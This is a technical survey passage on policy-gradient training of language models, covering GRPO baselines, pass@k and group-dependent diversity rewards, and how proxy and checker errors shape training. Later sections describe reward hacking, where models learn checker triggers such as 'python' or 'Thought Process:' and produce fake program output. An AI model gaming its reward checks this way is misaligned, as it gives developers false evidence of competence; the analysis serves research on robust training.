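This explains a common heuristic that multiplies GRPO's advantages by the failure rate, $1-\hat p$, to emphasise hard prompts. The surrogate for this heuristic is $\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The second term is the standard deviation of the reward, which is largest at $p=0.5$, so it acts as a regulariser that discourages the policy from becoming completely certain.

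The recipe is exact only for very large groups, because $\hat p$ includes the answer's own reward and appears in both factors. For pass@2 with four samples, it gives 9/8 times the leave-one-out values in the earlier table, so it has the same bias towards pass@1. This bias shrinks as the group grows.

### How a group mean can remove the pass@1 term

A different use of the group mean shifts the objective away from pass@1. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, draw exactly $k$ answers per prompt. With $k=n$, expected improvement is nonzero only if exactly one answer is correct, so many groups produce no update. They instead pick one correct answer at random, give it an effective reward of 1 minus the group's mean reward, and give all other answers 0. If $m$ of the $k$ answers are correct, the chosen answer gets $1-m/k$, so every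 group with both successes and failures produces an update.

The effect on the objective follows in two steps. Without the subtraction, the winner would get 1, and the average update would match that of rejection sampling with $k$ answers. The objective of rejection sampling can also be written as

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac1j\,\text{pass@}j.$$

The subtraction takes $m/k$ from the winner. Each of the $m$ correct answers is the winner with probability $1/m$, so each loses $1/k$ on average, whatever $m$ is. Removing $1/k$ from every correct answer removes exactly REINFORCE's estimate of the pass@1 gradient, so the sum now starts at $j=2$.

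Unlike an ordinary baseline, this one changes the objective, because the code subtracts the mean only from a winning sample that it chose for being correct. With $k=5$, the weight of a prompt falls from 3.36 to 2.36 at $p=0.2$ and from 1.25 to 0.25 at $p=0.8$. The objective therefore gives much less weight to prompts that the policy usually answers correctly.

Mahajan and colleagues mainly applied this to a population of five policies that share one language model and contribute one answer each. The derivation above covers the simpler case where one policy produces all the answers. They compared the group-mean method with expected improvement, which targets pass@5 exactly, on small Sudoku grids and on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. Each figure is a pass@5 percentage averaged over three runs.

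| Task | Policies | Group mean | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | One | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Sudoku | Five | 80.3 | 75.9 |
| Logic puzzles | One | 90.6 | 86.5 |
| Logic puzzles | Five | 93.2 | 88.5 |

The group-mean method had the higher average in all four comparisons, although with a single policy on Sudoku the difference was small and its direction varied between runs. Training on an objective that differs from the target can therefore produce a higher score on the target, if more of the samples provide a usable signal.

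## When a reward depends on the other samples, subtracting the mean changes the goal

Subtracting a group's average reward doesn't change the training goal when each output's reward depends only on that output. But some developers reward an output for differing from the rest of its group, for winning comparisons within the group, or for helping the group match a target distribution. Changing one output then changes the rewards of the others, so their average depends on that output and the baseline identity no longer holds. For example, subtracting the leave-one-out average shifted pass@2 training towards pass@1.

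### An output's own value and its effect on the group

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, derive the effect for any reward that treats an output's groupmates alike. Let $y_1,\dots,y_G$ be independent outputs to one prompt with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and let the objective $J$ be the expected average reward of the group. Two functions of a single output determine the result:

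$$\text{own}(y)=\mathbb{E}[r_1\mid y_1=y],\qquad \text{ext}(y)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=2}^{G}r_j\;\Big|\;y_1=y\Big].$$

The first is the reward that $y$ can expect for itself. The second, its *externality*, is the total reward that its groupmates can expect when $y$ is in the group. Each method multiplies the log-probability gradient of $y$ by a different combination of the two:

- The gradient of $J$ uses $\text{own}(y)+\text{ext}(y)$, because $y$ affects the group's total reward through its own reward and through everyone else's.
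- REINFORCE without a group baseline uses only $\text{own}(y)$.
- RLOO subtracts the average reward of the $G-1$ groupmates, which is $\text{ext}(y)/(G-1)$ in expectation. It therefore uses $\text{own}(y)-\text{ext}(y)/(G-1)$.

GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which is what "GRPO" means in the rest of this section, has RLOO's expected update multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. Up to such constant factors, every method follows

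$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 for the true gradient, 0 for REINFORCE and $-1/(G-1)$ for GRPO. With an ordinary reward, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every output, so it drops out and the methods agree. With a group-dependent reward, GRPO's negative $\alpha$ makes an output less likely if it raises its groupmates' rewards. Gao, Shi and colleagues compare this to a tournament in which each output tries to beat the others.

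*Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO with a reward that penalises answers for being common in their group. The baseline introduces bias even though the reward does not contain $\theta$. According to Gao, Shi and colleagues, the paper defends the method as unbiased because $\theta$ is absent from the reward.

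### How much of a diversity bonus survives

Suppose the policy writes two answers with quality scores $q_1$ and $q_2$, and both earn a bonus $\lambda$ if they differ. The bonus cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean reward, leaving effective rewards of $(q_1-q_2)/2$ and $(q_2-q_1)/2$ whatever the value of $\lambda$. Two different but equally good answers therefore get zero, as do two copies of one good answer. Clipping and division by the standard deviation cannot restore the bonus, because they act after the mean is subtracted.

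In larger groups, let the bonus be $\lambda$ times the share of groupmates that differ from the output. An output $y$ then has an expected bonus of $\lambda(1-\pi_\theta(y))$. It also adds $\lambda/(G-1)$ to the bonus of each groupmate that differs from it, which raises their combined bonus by the same amount in expectation. The bonus therefore has weight $1+\alpha$ in the update and 2 in the true gradient.

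| Method | $\alpha$ | Share of the bonus kept, $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| REINFORCE | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| GRPO | $-1/(G-1)$ | 0 | 1/3 | 3/7 |

GRPO keeps a share of $\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$, which approaches one half as the group grows but never reaches it. If a bonus depends on sets of $m$ outputs instead of pairs, the share is $\frac{G-m}{m(G-1)}$, which is always below $1/m$.

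GRPO still has an effective objective here, which is average quality plus the share of $\lambda$ that remains after subtracting the mean, times the chance that two samples differ. A developer can therefore restore the intended objective by multiplying $\lambda$ by 3 with four samples or by 7/3 with eight, but no value of $\lambda$ works with two samples.

### Bonuses that no coefficient can repair

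The repair relies on the bonus being symmetric, meaning that both outputs in a pair earn the same amount from it. The reward in DARLING, the method from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is asymmetric because it multiplies each output's quality score by the share of other outputs in its group that have a different meaning. *Creative Priming* (2026) also trains with GRPO on products of quality and diversity.

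A poor but unusual answer gets a low reward because of its quality, but it makes the good answers in its group more distinctive and so raises their rewards. The true gradient gives it credit for this, whereas GRPO penalises it. Changing $\lambda$ rescales both effects together and cannot reverse the sign of one of them.

For any reward built from pairs, Gao, Shi and colleagues split the reward $y$ gets from being paired with $y'$ into a symmetric part, which both outputs receive equally, and an antisymmetric part, which one output gains and the other loses. The update weights the symmetric part by $1+\alpha$ and the antisymmetric part by $1-\alpha$. The true gradient contains only the symmetric part, because moving reward between outputs doesn't change the total. GRPO weights the antisymmetric part by $G/(G-1)$, and with two samples its update contains only that part.

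In calculations that combined graded quality scores with continuous distances between outputs, GRPO with the intended coefficient reached 0.3%, 61% and 70% of the group objective achieved by unbiased training, for groups of two, four and eight. With the best coefficient tried, it reached 11%, 89% and 96%. In groups of eight, a larger bonus therefore recovers most of the loss, although it cannot make the update correct.

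### Win rates within the group

Pref-GRPO rewards each output by the fraction of the other outputs in its group that it beats. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate in a group is always 1/2, whatever the policy. The true gradient of the group average is therefore zero.

GRPO still trains on these win rates, and it gives them extra weight when a developer combines them with an ordinary reward. Subtracting the group mean multiplies the expected update from an ordinary reward by $(G-1)/G$, but it doesn't shrink the update from win rates, because their mean is constant. Relative to the ordinary reward, a win rate therefore counts $G/(G-1)$ times as much as the developer specified, which is twice as much with two samples and 14% more with eight. If win rates are the only reward, the only effect is larger steps.

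Win rates can also produce an update that doesn't optimise any objective. Suppose three answers beat each other like rock, paper and scissors, and the policy gives rock a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. Counting ties as half, the expected win rates are 0.5 for rock, 0.625 for paper and 0.375 for scissors, so training makes paper more likely. Once paper is common, scissors has the highest win rate, and once scissors is common, rock does. The policy can keep changing in this way without improving any fixed score.

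Even when the comparisons don't form a circle, there is usually no objective. If the update is the gradient of a function of the policy's probabilities, making paper more common must change the push on rock by the same amount as making rock more common changes the push on paper. An antisymmetric reward gives these two changes opposite signs. The conflict disappears only in special cases, such as when the margin of every comparison is the difference between two fixed scores, which makes the reward act like an ordinary one. For the same reason, GRPO generally has no effective objective with DARLING's reward when the group has more than two outputs.

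### Crediting an output with what it adds

Gao, Shi and colleagues correct the bias by comparing the group with and without each output. Let $\bar r(\mathcal G)$ be the group's average reward, and let $\bar r(\mathcal G\setminus y_i)$ be the average after removing $y_i$ and recalculating the other rewards. Their method, Team-GRPO, uses the effective reward

$$A_i=G\,\big[\bar r(\mathcal G)-\bar r(\mathcal G\setminus y_i)\big].$$

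The subtracted term does not involve $y_i$, so the baseline identity applies again and the expected update points along $\nabla J$. The leave-two-out baseline also corrects max@k training by comparing groups with and without an output.

Suppose a group contains three copies of an answer with quality 1 and one different answer with quality 0.6, and $\lambda=0.3$. Each copy receives a reward of $1+0.3/3=1.1$, the different answer receives $0.6+0.3=0.9$, and the average is 1.05. GRPO gives the different answer an advantage of $0.9-1.05=-0.15$, which makes it less likely. But without that answer, the three copies would receive no bonus and the average would fall to 1. Team-GRPO therefore gives the different answer an advantage of $4\times(1.05-1)=0.2$ and each copy about −0.07.

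For rewards built from pairs, the recalculation reuses comparisons already made. If a judge scores the whole set, the recalculation needs $G$ extra judge calls. With two samples, removing one leaves no pair to compare, so Team-GRPO instead subtracts an estimate based on the other sample and the rest of the batch. The correction also adds noise. In one exact calculation, its variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times RLOO's for groups of four or more and over five times RLOO's for groups of three.

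Other researchers had already built similar corrections for particular rewards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, measure how much a group's diversity score changes when they remove an output. They add this amount to the advantage after GRPO has normalised the correctness rewards, so the group mean is not subtracted from it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over six maths benchmarks rose from 47.2% with GRPO to 52.8%. GRPO had no diversity bonus in this comparison, so the result does not show how much the form of the correction contributed. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards groups for coverage. For each output, it subtracts the coverage that the group would have without that output, and it proves that this baseline is unbiased.

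In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) independently found the bias while training models to sample from a stated distribution. They reward an answer $y$ with $2t(y)$, where $t(y)$ is its target probability, minus twice the share of the other samples in the group that gave the same answer. Doubling the share makes up for ignoring the externality, so the expected update is correct before GRPO subtracts the group mean. They prove that, in a group of $G$ samples, the subtraction adds a pull of weight $1/G$ towards giving the same answer repeatedly. With two samples, the policy ends up always giving the most likely answer. With larger groups, a sufficiently flexible policy ends within a total variation distance of $1/(G-2)$ from the target, or 0.016 with the 64 samples they used. When they asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, its probability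 of heads was 68% before this training and 4% after.

*Qwen-Audio-Jev* (Peixin Chen, Zhigao Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in training an audio model to give calibrated probabilities. It also counts the interaction between samples twice, and avoids the remaining bias with a baseline that leaves the sampled answer out of every pair.

### Where training ends up

Gao, Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen3.5-9B. In the first experiment, the model chose among four options, with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and earned a diversity bonus. The table shows its final probabilities for the four options.

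| Method | Group size | $\lambda$ | Best option | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 1 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| REINFORCE | 8 | 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 1 | 54% | 29% | 14% | 4% |
| GRPO | 4 | 3 | 54% | 29% | 13% | 5% |

The last row confirms that tripling the bonus repairs GRPO with four samples. In all 12 runs where the theory gives a formula, the final probabilities differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.018 in total across the four options.

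The second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people in many countries gave. The model answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the goal was to match that country's distribution of answers, $t$. The reward for an answer $y$ was $2t(y)$ minus the share of the other samples in the group with the same answer. The expected group average of this reward is highest when the policy matches $t$.

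If 70% of people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no, the formula predicts that a model trained with Team-GRPO will answer yes 70% of the time, and one trained with REINFORCE 90% of the time. For GRPO, it predicts 100% with groups of two or four samples and 97% with groups of eight. Larger groups move GRPO towards REINFORCE's 90%, which is still higher than the share of people who answer yes.

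The next table shows the error on unseen questions, measured as the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the survey's. The untrained model's error was 0.20.

| Method | $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| REINFORCE | 0.13 | same expected update | same expected update |
| Arabi and colleagues' reward, mean subtracted | same as GRPO | 0.10 | 0.07 |
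| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With two samples, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of the questions, at least 90% of its answers were identical. Arabi and colleagues' method caught up with Team-GRPO by eight samples, as expected from a bias that shrinks with group size.

The third experiment used open-ended prompts from NoveltyBench and a reward of $q(1+2D)$, where $q$ is a reward model's quality score and $D$ is the answer's average distance from the other answers in its group. The benchmark draws ten answers per prompt, counts how many are distinct, and calculates a utility that gives credit only for good answers that are new.

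| Model | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, $G=2$ | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, $G=2$ | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, $G=8$ | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, $G=8$ | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

GRPO produced better single answers because it trained almost entirely on quality. With two samples, its effective reward is the quality difference multiplied by $(1+2D)/2$, so a larger distance $D$ only strengthens the preference for the better answer. As a result, raising the diversity coefficient from 0.25 to 2 made GRPO's outputs less varied. The GRPO policy had also moved further from the initial model, but Team-GRPO still had higher utility at equal KL divergence.

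A weakened bonus can still be useful. In DARLING's own experiments with groups of eight, Llama-3.1-8B gave 5.28 distinct answers on NoveltyBench before training, 5.49 after training with the diversity reward, and 2.08 after training on quality alone. Gao, Shi and colleagues used different models, rewards and measures of difference, but DARLING's result is consistent with GRPO reducing the bonus without removing it.

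### Does the designer want the highest group total?

The analysis so far assumes the goal is the group's average reward. A designer might instead want to judge each output by its own reward while holding its groupmates fixed, which corresponds to $\alpha=0$. Gao, Shi and colleagues reply that GRPO does not do this either, because its $\alpha$ is negative at every group size. A negative $\alpha$ rewards an output for lowering its groupmates' rewards, which they argue no designer wants. They also note that most of the methods they examined are evaluated on properties of the whole set, such as coverage or distance to a target distribution. They give an unbiased estimator for any chosen $\alpha$.

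The reply is convincing for small groups. Anschel and colleagues used 32 samples, and at that size GRPO keeps 15/31 of a pairwise bonus and REINFORCE keeps 1/2, so a designer who wants $\alpha=0$ loses very little.

Maximising the group average would be a mistake when rewards have a fixed total. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write hard optimisation problems and ranks the valid ones in each group by how rare their structure is. The rarity scores of the valid problems always average 0.5, so Team-GRPO would cancel the incentive to write problems that are rarer than the other valid ones. GRPO preserves that incentive, as the researchers intended.

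## Which proxy errors each transformation strengthens or weakens

Two proxies with the same number of errors can have very different effects on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why. If the policy has a separate softmax score for each output, following the exact gradient changes the score of output $y$ at a rate of

$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(R(y)-\bar R\big),$$

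where $\bar R$ is the policy's current average proxy reward. An error therefore matters little if the policy rarely writes the output. For likely outputs, the effect depends on whether the proxy places them above or below the average.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

| Proxy error | Usual effect on the true reward |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy ends up exploiting the proxy |
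| A bad output that is likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: progress slows |
| An output gets a wrong score below the average | Benign, unless it is the best output |
| An improbable output gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre output that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial: progress speeds up |

The result on improbable outputs holds only for a limited training time, so an error that is benign early in a run can become harmful later. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and training on the true reward produce similar policies if the outputs the proxy misjudges are rare enough at the start, but the permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with training time. The rare exploit in the earlier example had a probability of 1% under the reference policy and 91% at the KL-penalised optimum.

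The most surprising case is a proxy error that helps by making the best output more likely. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 69%, and a bad one has a reward of −1 and a probability of 30%. The average reward is 0.26. The mediocre output's score rises at a rate of 0.37 and the best output's at only 0.007. An output becomes more likely only if its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average rate, which is 0.14 here, so the best output becomes less likely. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, the best output's score rises at 0.02 and the average rate is negative, so the best output becomes more likely.

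Let $p$ be the best output's initial probability. Shang and colleagues prove that, under suitable starting conditions, getting close to the best reward takes time at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward, and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ with the proxy that gives the mediocre output a lower reward. The gap grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, but the exponents are so close that the theorem doesn't guarantee a long delay at any particular $p$. In simulations with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled. It stalled for longer when $p$ was smaller.

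The true reward has the higher variance at the start, so low initial variance, which Razin and colleagues had linked to slow learning, does not explain this result. The true reward's variance collapses once the policy almost always gives the mediocre output.

The theorem assumes that raising one output's score does not directly affect another's. If the mediocre and best outputs share features, as a rough draft and a polished answer might, rewarding the mediocre one can also raise the best one's score. If their features conflict, the mediocre output can permanently prevent the policy from learning the best one. The theory also covers only one prompt and exact gradients.

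### Two tests on language models

Developers usually choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred output highest. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the dispreferred outputs score below the policy's average, since training would rarely reinforce them.

Four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters were trained using RLOO and 13 reward models, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to outputs the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help, although the theory suggests it should.

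In the second test, Shang and colleagues studied partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the initial model, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

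In some exceptions, partial credit taught both constraints quickly despite a large initial difference. Partial credit can also be necessary if the model almost never meets both constraints, because the all-or-nothing reward then gives it almost nothing to learn from.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make partial credit more attractive than the developer intended. If one of four answers meets one constraint and the others meet none, their rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The first answer's effective reward is 1.73, the same as a fully correct answer would get among three failures. Reducing the partial credit to 0.1 would not change this.

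### Which transformations change an error's class

Adding a constant to every output's reward shifts $R(y)$ and $\bar R$ equally, so it cannot turn a harmful error into a benign one. With old data or clipping, however, an offset can change the expected update, as shown earlier. Multiplying rewards by a positive constant keeps every output on the same side of the average. But under a fixed KL penalty, a constant above 1 strengthens the pull toward every overrated output, and a constant below 1 weakens it.

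A nonlinear function can move an output from above the average reward to below it, or the reverse. Suppose a policy's outputs score 0, 2 and 5 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the effective rewards after subtracting the average.

| Function applied to the score | Middle output | Top output | Middle as a share of top |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 3.40 | 12% |
| Square | −2.20 | 18.80 | −12% |
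| Square root | 0.54 | 1.36 | 40% |
| Cap at 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

If the middle output is bad and the proxy overrates it, squaring makes the error benign. If the top output exploits the proxy, squaring makes the problem worse, and a cap or a square root helps. But if the top output is excellent, a cap removes the incentive to prefer it to the middle one. No single transformation protects against errors in both places, so the right choice depends on where the proxy's errors are.

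All-or-nothing scoring is an extreme convex transformation of partial credit, since it reduces 0.5 to 0 and leaves 1 unchanged. Saturating rewards are concave transformations, which raise partial credit relative to full credit.

### A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers

A right-or-wrong reward has no intermediate values, so the checker's error rate on each prompt matters most. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, the checker accepts $0.01+0.99\times0.05=5.95\%$ of its answers, and $0.0495/0.0595=83\%$ of those are wrong. If the policy answers correctly 50% of the time, only 5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

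In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation weights the hard prompt 2.1 times as heavily as the medium one, because the checker's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.237 on the hard prompt and 0.499 on the medium one. With a perfect checker, the arcsine weight derived earlier would give a ratio of 5.0. The false positives reduce the ratio by increasing the standard deviation of rewards on the hard prompt.

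In groups of eight, the false positives raise the share of hard-prompt groups that produce an update from 8% to 39%. Four-fifths of the groups in that 39% contain no correct answer. DAPO's filter removes groups whose answers all get the same reward, so it would keep these.

### Random errors slow learning

These numbers do not yet show that training fails. If the checker's errors are random, a correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong one only 0.05 on average. For a false-positive rate $\rho_+$ and a false-negative rate $\rho_-$, the expected reward is

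$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R\mid R^*]=\rho_+ + J\,R^*,\qquad J=1-\rho_+-\rho_-,$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde R$ the checker's. Random errors thus act on average like a reward transformation, adding an offset of $\rho_+$ and multiplying the true reward by $J$.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that under GRPO the average effective rewards of correct and wrong answers differ by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards. In the example, this gap is 60% smaller on the hard prompt than it would be with a perfect checker, and 5% smaller on the medium prompt. The paper's model predicts that random errors slow training without changing where it ends if $J$ is positive, and that correct answers disappear if $J$ is negative. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems confirmed that learning reverses when $J$ changes sign.

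With a KL penalty, random errors also lower the success rate that training converges to, because they multiply the reward by $J$, which is equivalent to raising the penalty strength from $\beta$ to $\beta/J$. In the running example, with an initial success rate of 0.2 and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal success rate is 65% with a perfect checker. With 5% false positives and 20% false negatives, $J=0.75$ and the optimum falls to 53%. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors also lower the success rate that an idealised version of GRPO with a KL penalty converges to.

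The type of error also matters more than $J$ implies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at $J=0.3$, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect checker. Models also differed in how much error they tolerated. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped, against 76% with none flipped, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

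### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The outcome changes if the accepted wrong answers have something in common. Suppose the checker accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and 5% of the policy's wrong answers initially contain it. The error rate starts out the same as before, but training can now raise it by making the phrase more common.

The policy here has one softmax score for each of three kinds of answer: correct ones, wrong ones with the phrase and wrong ones without it. On the hard prompt, the exact gradient raises the true success rate from 1% to a peak of about 2.9%, when the checker accepts 55% of answers. By the time the checker accepts 98%, the success rate has fallen below 1%. Correct answers and wrong answers with the phrase have the same effective reward, but the wrong ones start out five times as common, so their score rises faster. On the medium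 prompt, correct answers start out 20 times as common as wrong ones with the phrase, and they come to dominate.

For a single prompt, dividing by the standard deviation changes only how fast training moves along this path. But if prompts share parameters, the extra weight on the hard prompt could help the phrase spread to other prompts.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such triggers on arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write fake program output with an arbitrary number in it, and its accuracy collapsed. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word but mostly kept reasoning correctly afterwards, and its accuracy levelled off below normal. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 0.6% with the "python" trigger and 64.3% with "Certainly", against 85.6% with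 a clean checker.

The result depended largely on how often the trigger appeared in the initial outputs and whether outputs containing it were better or worse than average under the true reward. Common triggers that came with poor answers caused collapse, while rare ones faded. Triggers that came with good answers spread even if they were rare, and accuracy then levelled off. This resembles Shang and colleagues' classification by probability and position relative to the average, except that here the position is measured with the true reward.

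The checker's initial error rate predicted the final result poorly. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct number. Accepting only wrong answers on one side of the correct number halved the range of false positives but gave a worse final result, because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. False negatives did much less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and improved later than usual.

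Both patterns occur with checkers used in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which a language-model judge accepted. By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) finds that false positives from weak unit tests did not grow during training in any of three model families. Nearly half of the reward from those false positives still went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks the developer could have identified in advance.

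### Max@k and errors at the top of the scale

Training for max@k credits an output with its expected improvement over the best of $k-1$ other samples, so scoring above the average is no longer enough. The consequences described here for a flawed proxy are derived from that formula, not from experiments.

Let $F(r)$ be the share of the policy's outputs that score below $r$, and assume ties are rare. A small increase in an output's score $r$ adds to its improvement only if all $k-1$ other samples score lower, which happens with probability $F(r)^{k-1}$. This probability is therefore the slope of expected improvement with respect to $r$. With $k=8$, the slope is 0.008 at the median and 0.93 at the 99th percentile, so a small overestimate at the 99th percentile adds about 120 times as much effective reward as an equal one at the median.

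The earlier example has a poor output A, a good output B and an exploit C, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 8. For B and C, the next table shows how much their effective reward exceeds A's and how fast the exact gradient raises their scores. It omits a common factor of $k$.

| $k$ | B minus A | C minus A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
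| 4 | 0.69 | 6.51 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 5.76 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Ordinary training initially pushes B up five times as strongly as C, because B is far more common. Under max@k with $k=8$, the push on C is over three times the push on B. An exploit's rarity therefore gives much less protection under max@k.

The damage also depends on how the developer picks the final answer. If the exploit's probability rises to 10% and the same proxy picks the best of eight samples, the final answer is the exploit 57% of the time. A reliable judge would reject the exploit, so each exploit would only waste one sample.

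For right-or-wrong rewards, pass@k gives false positives the same credit as correct answers, but it gives much more weight to prompts with a low acceptance rate. With the checker above, pass@8 weights the 1% prompt about 120 times as heavily as the 50% prompt. A prompt's weight falls as the checker accepts more of its answers, so training slows only after the policy has learned an exploit and uses it often.

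The following table sets out which errors gain and lose influence under each transformation, relative to other errors and to genuine differences in quality.

| Transformation | Errors that gain influence | Errors that lose influence |
|---|---|---|
| Common offset, fresh samples | None | None |
| Concave function or cap | Errors among poor and middling outputs | Overrated outputs at the top |
| Convex function | Overrated outputs at the top | Errors among poor and middling outputs |
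| Division by the standard deviation | Small consistent errors among similar scores; checker errors on very hard or easy prompts | Errors in groups with widely spread scores |
| Max@k | Overrated outputs near the top | Errors at or below the middle |

### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how the proxy errs, they can try to undo the errors. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with one that equals the true reward on average. For a right-or-wrong checker, the replacement is

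$$\hat R=\frac{\tilde R-\rho_+}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

With a 5% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.07. The average reward is then $0.8\times1.27-0.2\times0.07=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For rewards with more than two levels, the method inverts a *confusion matrix*, which lists the probability of observing each reward level given each true level.

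The method requires either this matrix or repeated observations from which to estimate it. The estimation works only if the true reward is deterministic. The correction also adds variance. For a version of Q-learning, the upper bound on the number of samples needed grows by a factor of $1/J^2$, which is 1.8 in this example and 6.3 when each kind of error has a 30% rate. On five Atari games, the correction improved PPO's average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

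For a right-or-wrong checker, the formula only subtracts one constant and multiplies by another. Given the earlier results on shifting and scaling, its main effect in a policy gradient is to restore the reward's strength relative to the KL penalty, which would raise the optimum in the example from 53% back to 65%. If error rates differ between prompts, it also restores the balance between prompts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that GRPO's normalisation removes the correction entirely, so they apply it without the usual normalisation within the group.

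They also propose a *forward correction*, which needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the log-probability gradient by $\rho_-$ (0.2 in the example) for an accepted answer and by $\rho_--1$ (−0.8) for a rejected one. These weights are the observed rewards minus 0.8, so on fresh samples the correction is an ordinary offset. Any benefit must come from sampling noise, clipping, length normalisation or the absence of group normalisation. For instance, the correction gets a gradient from groups in which every answer is rejected, while GRPO does not.

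Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate by having a small language model reassess a random share of the answers the checker rejected. They assume that the answers the checker accepted are correct. The table shows average accuracy (%) over six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with second opinions | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
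| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction did 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points better than the plain checker. Using the second opinions directly as rewards did worse than the plain checker on three of the four models, possibly because those opinions introduced false positives. The comparison does not separate the effect of the correction from that of the change in normalisation, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the error rate.

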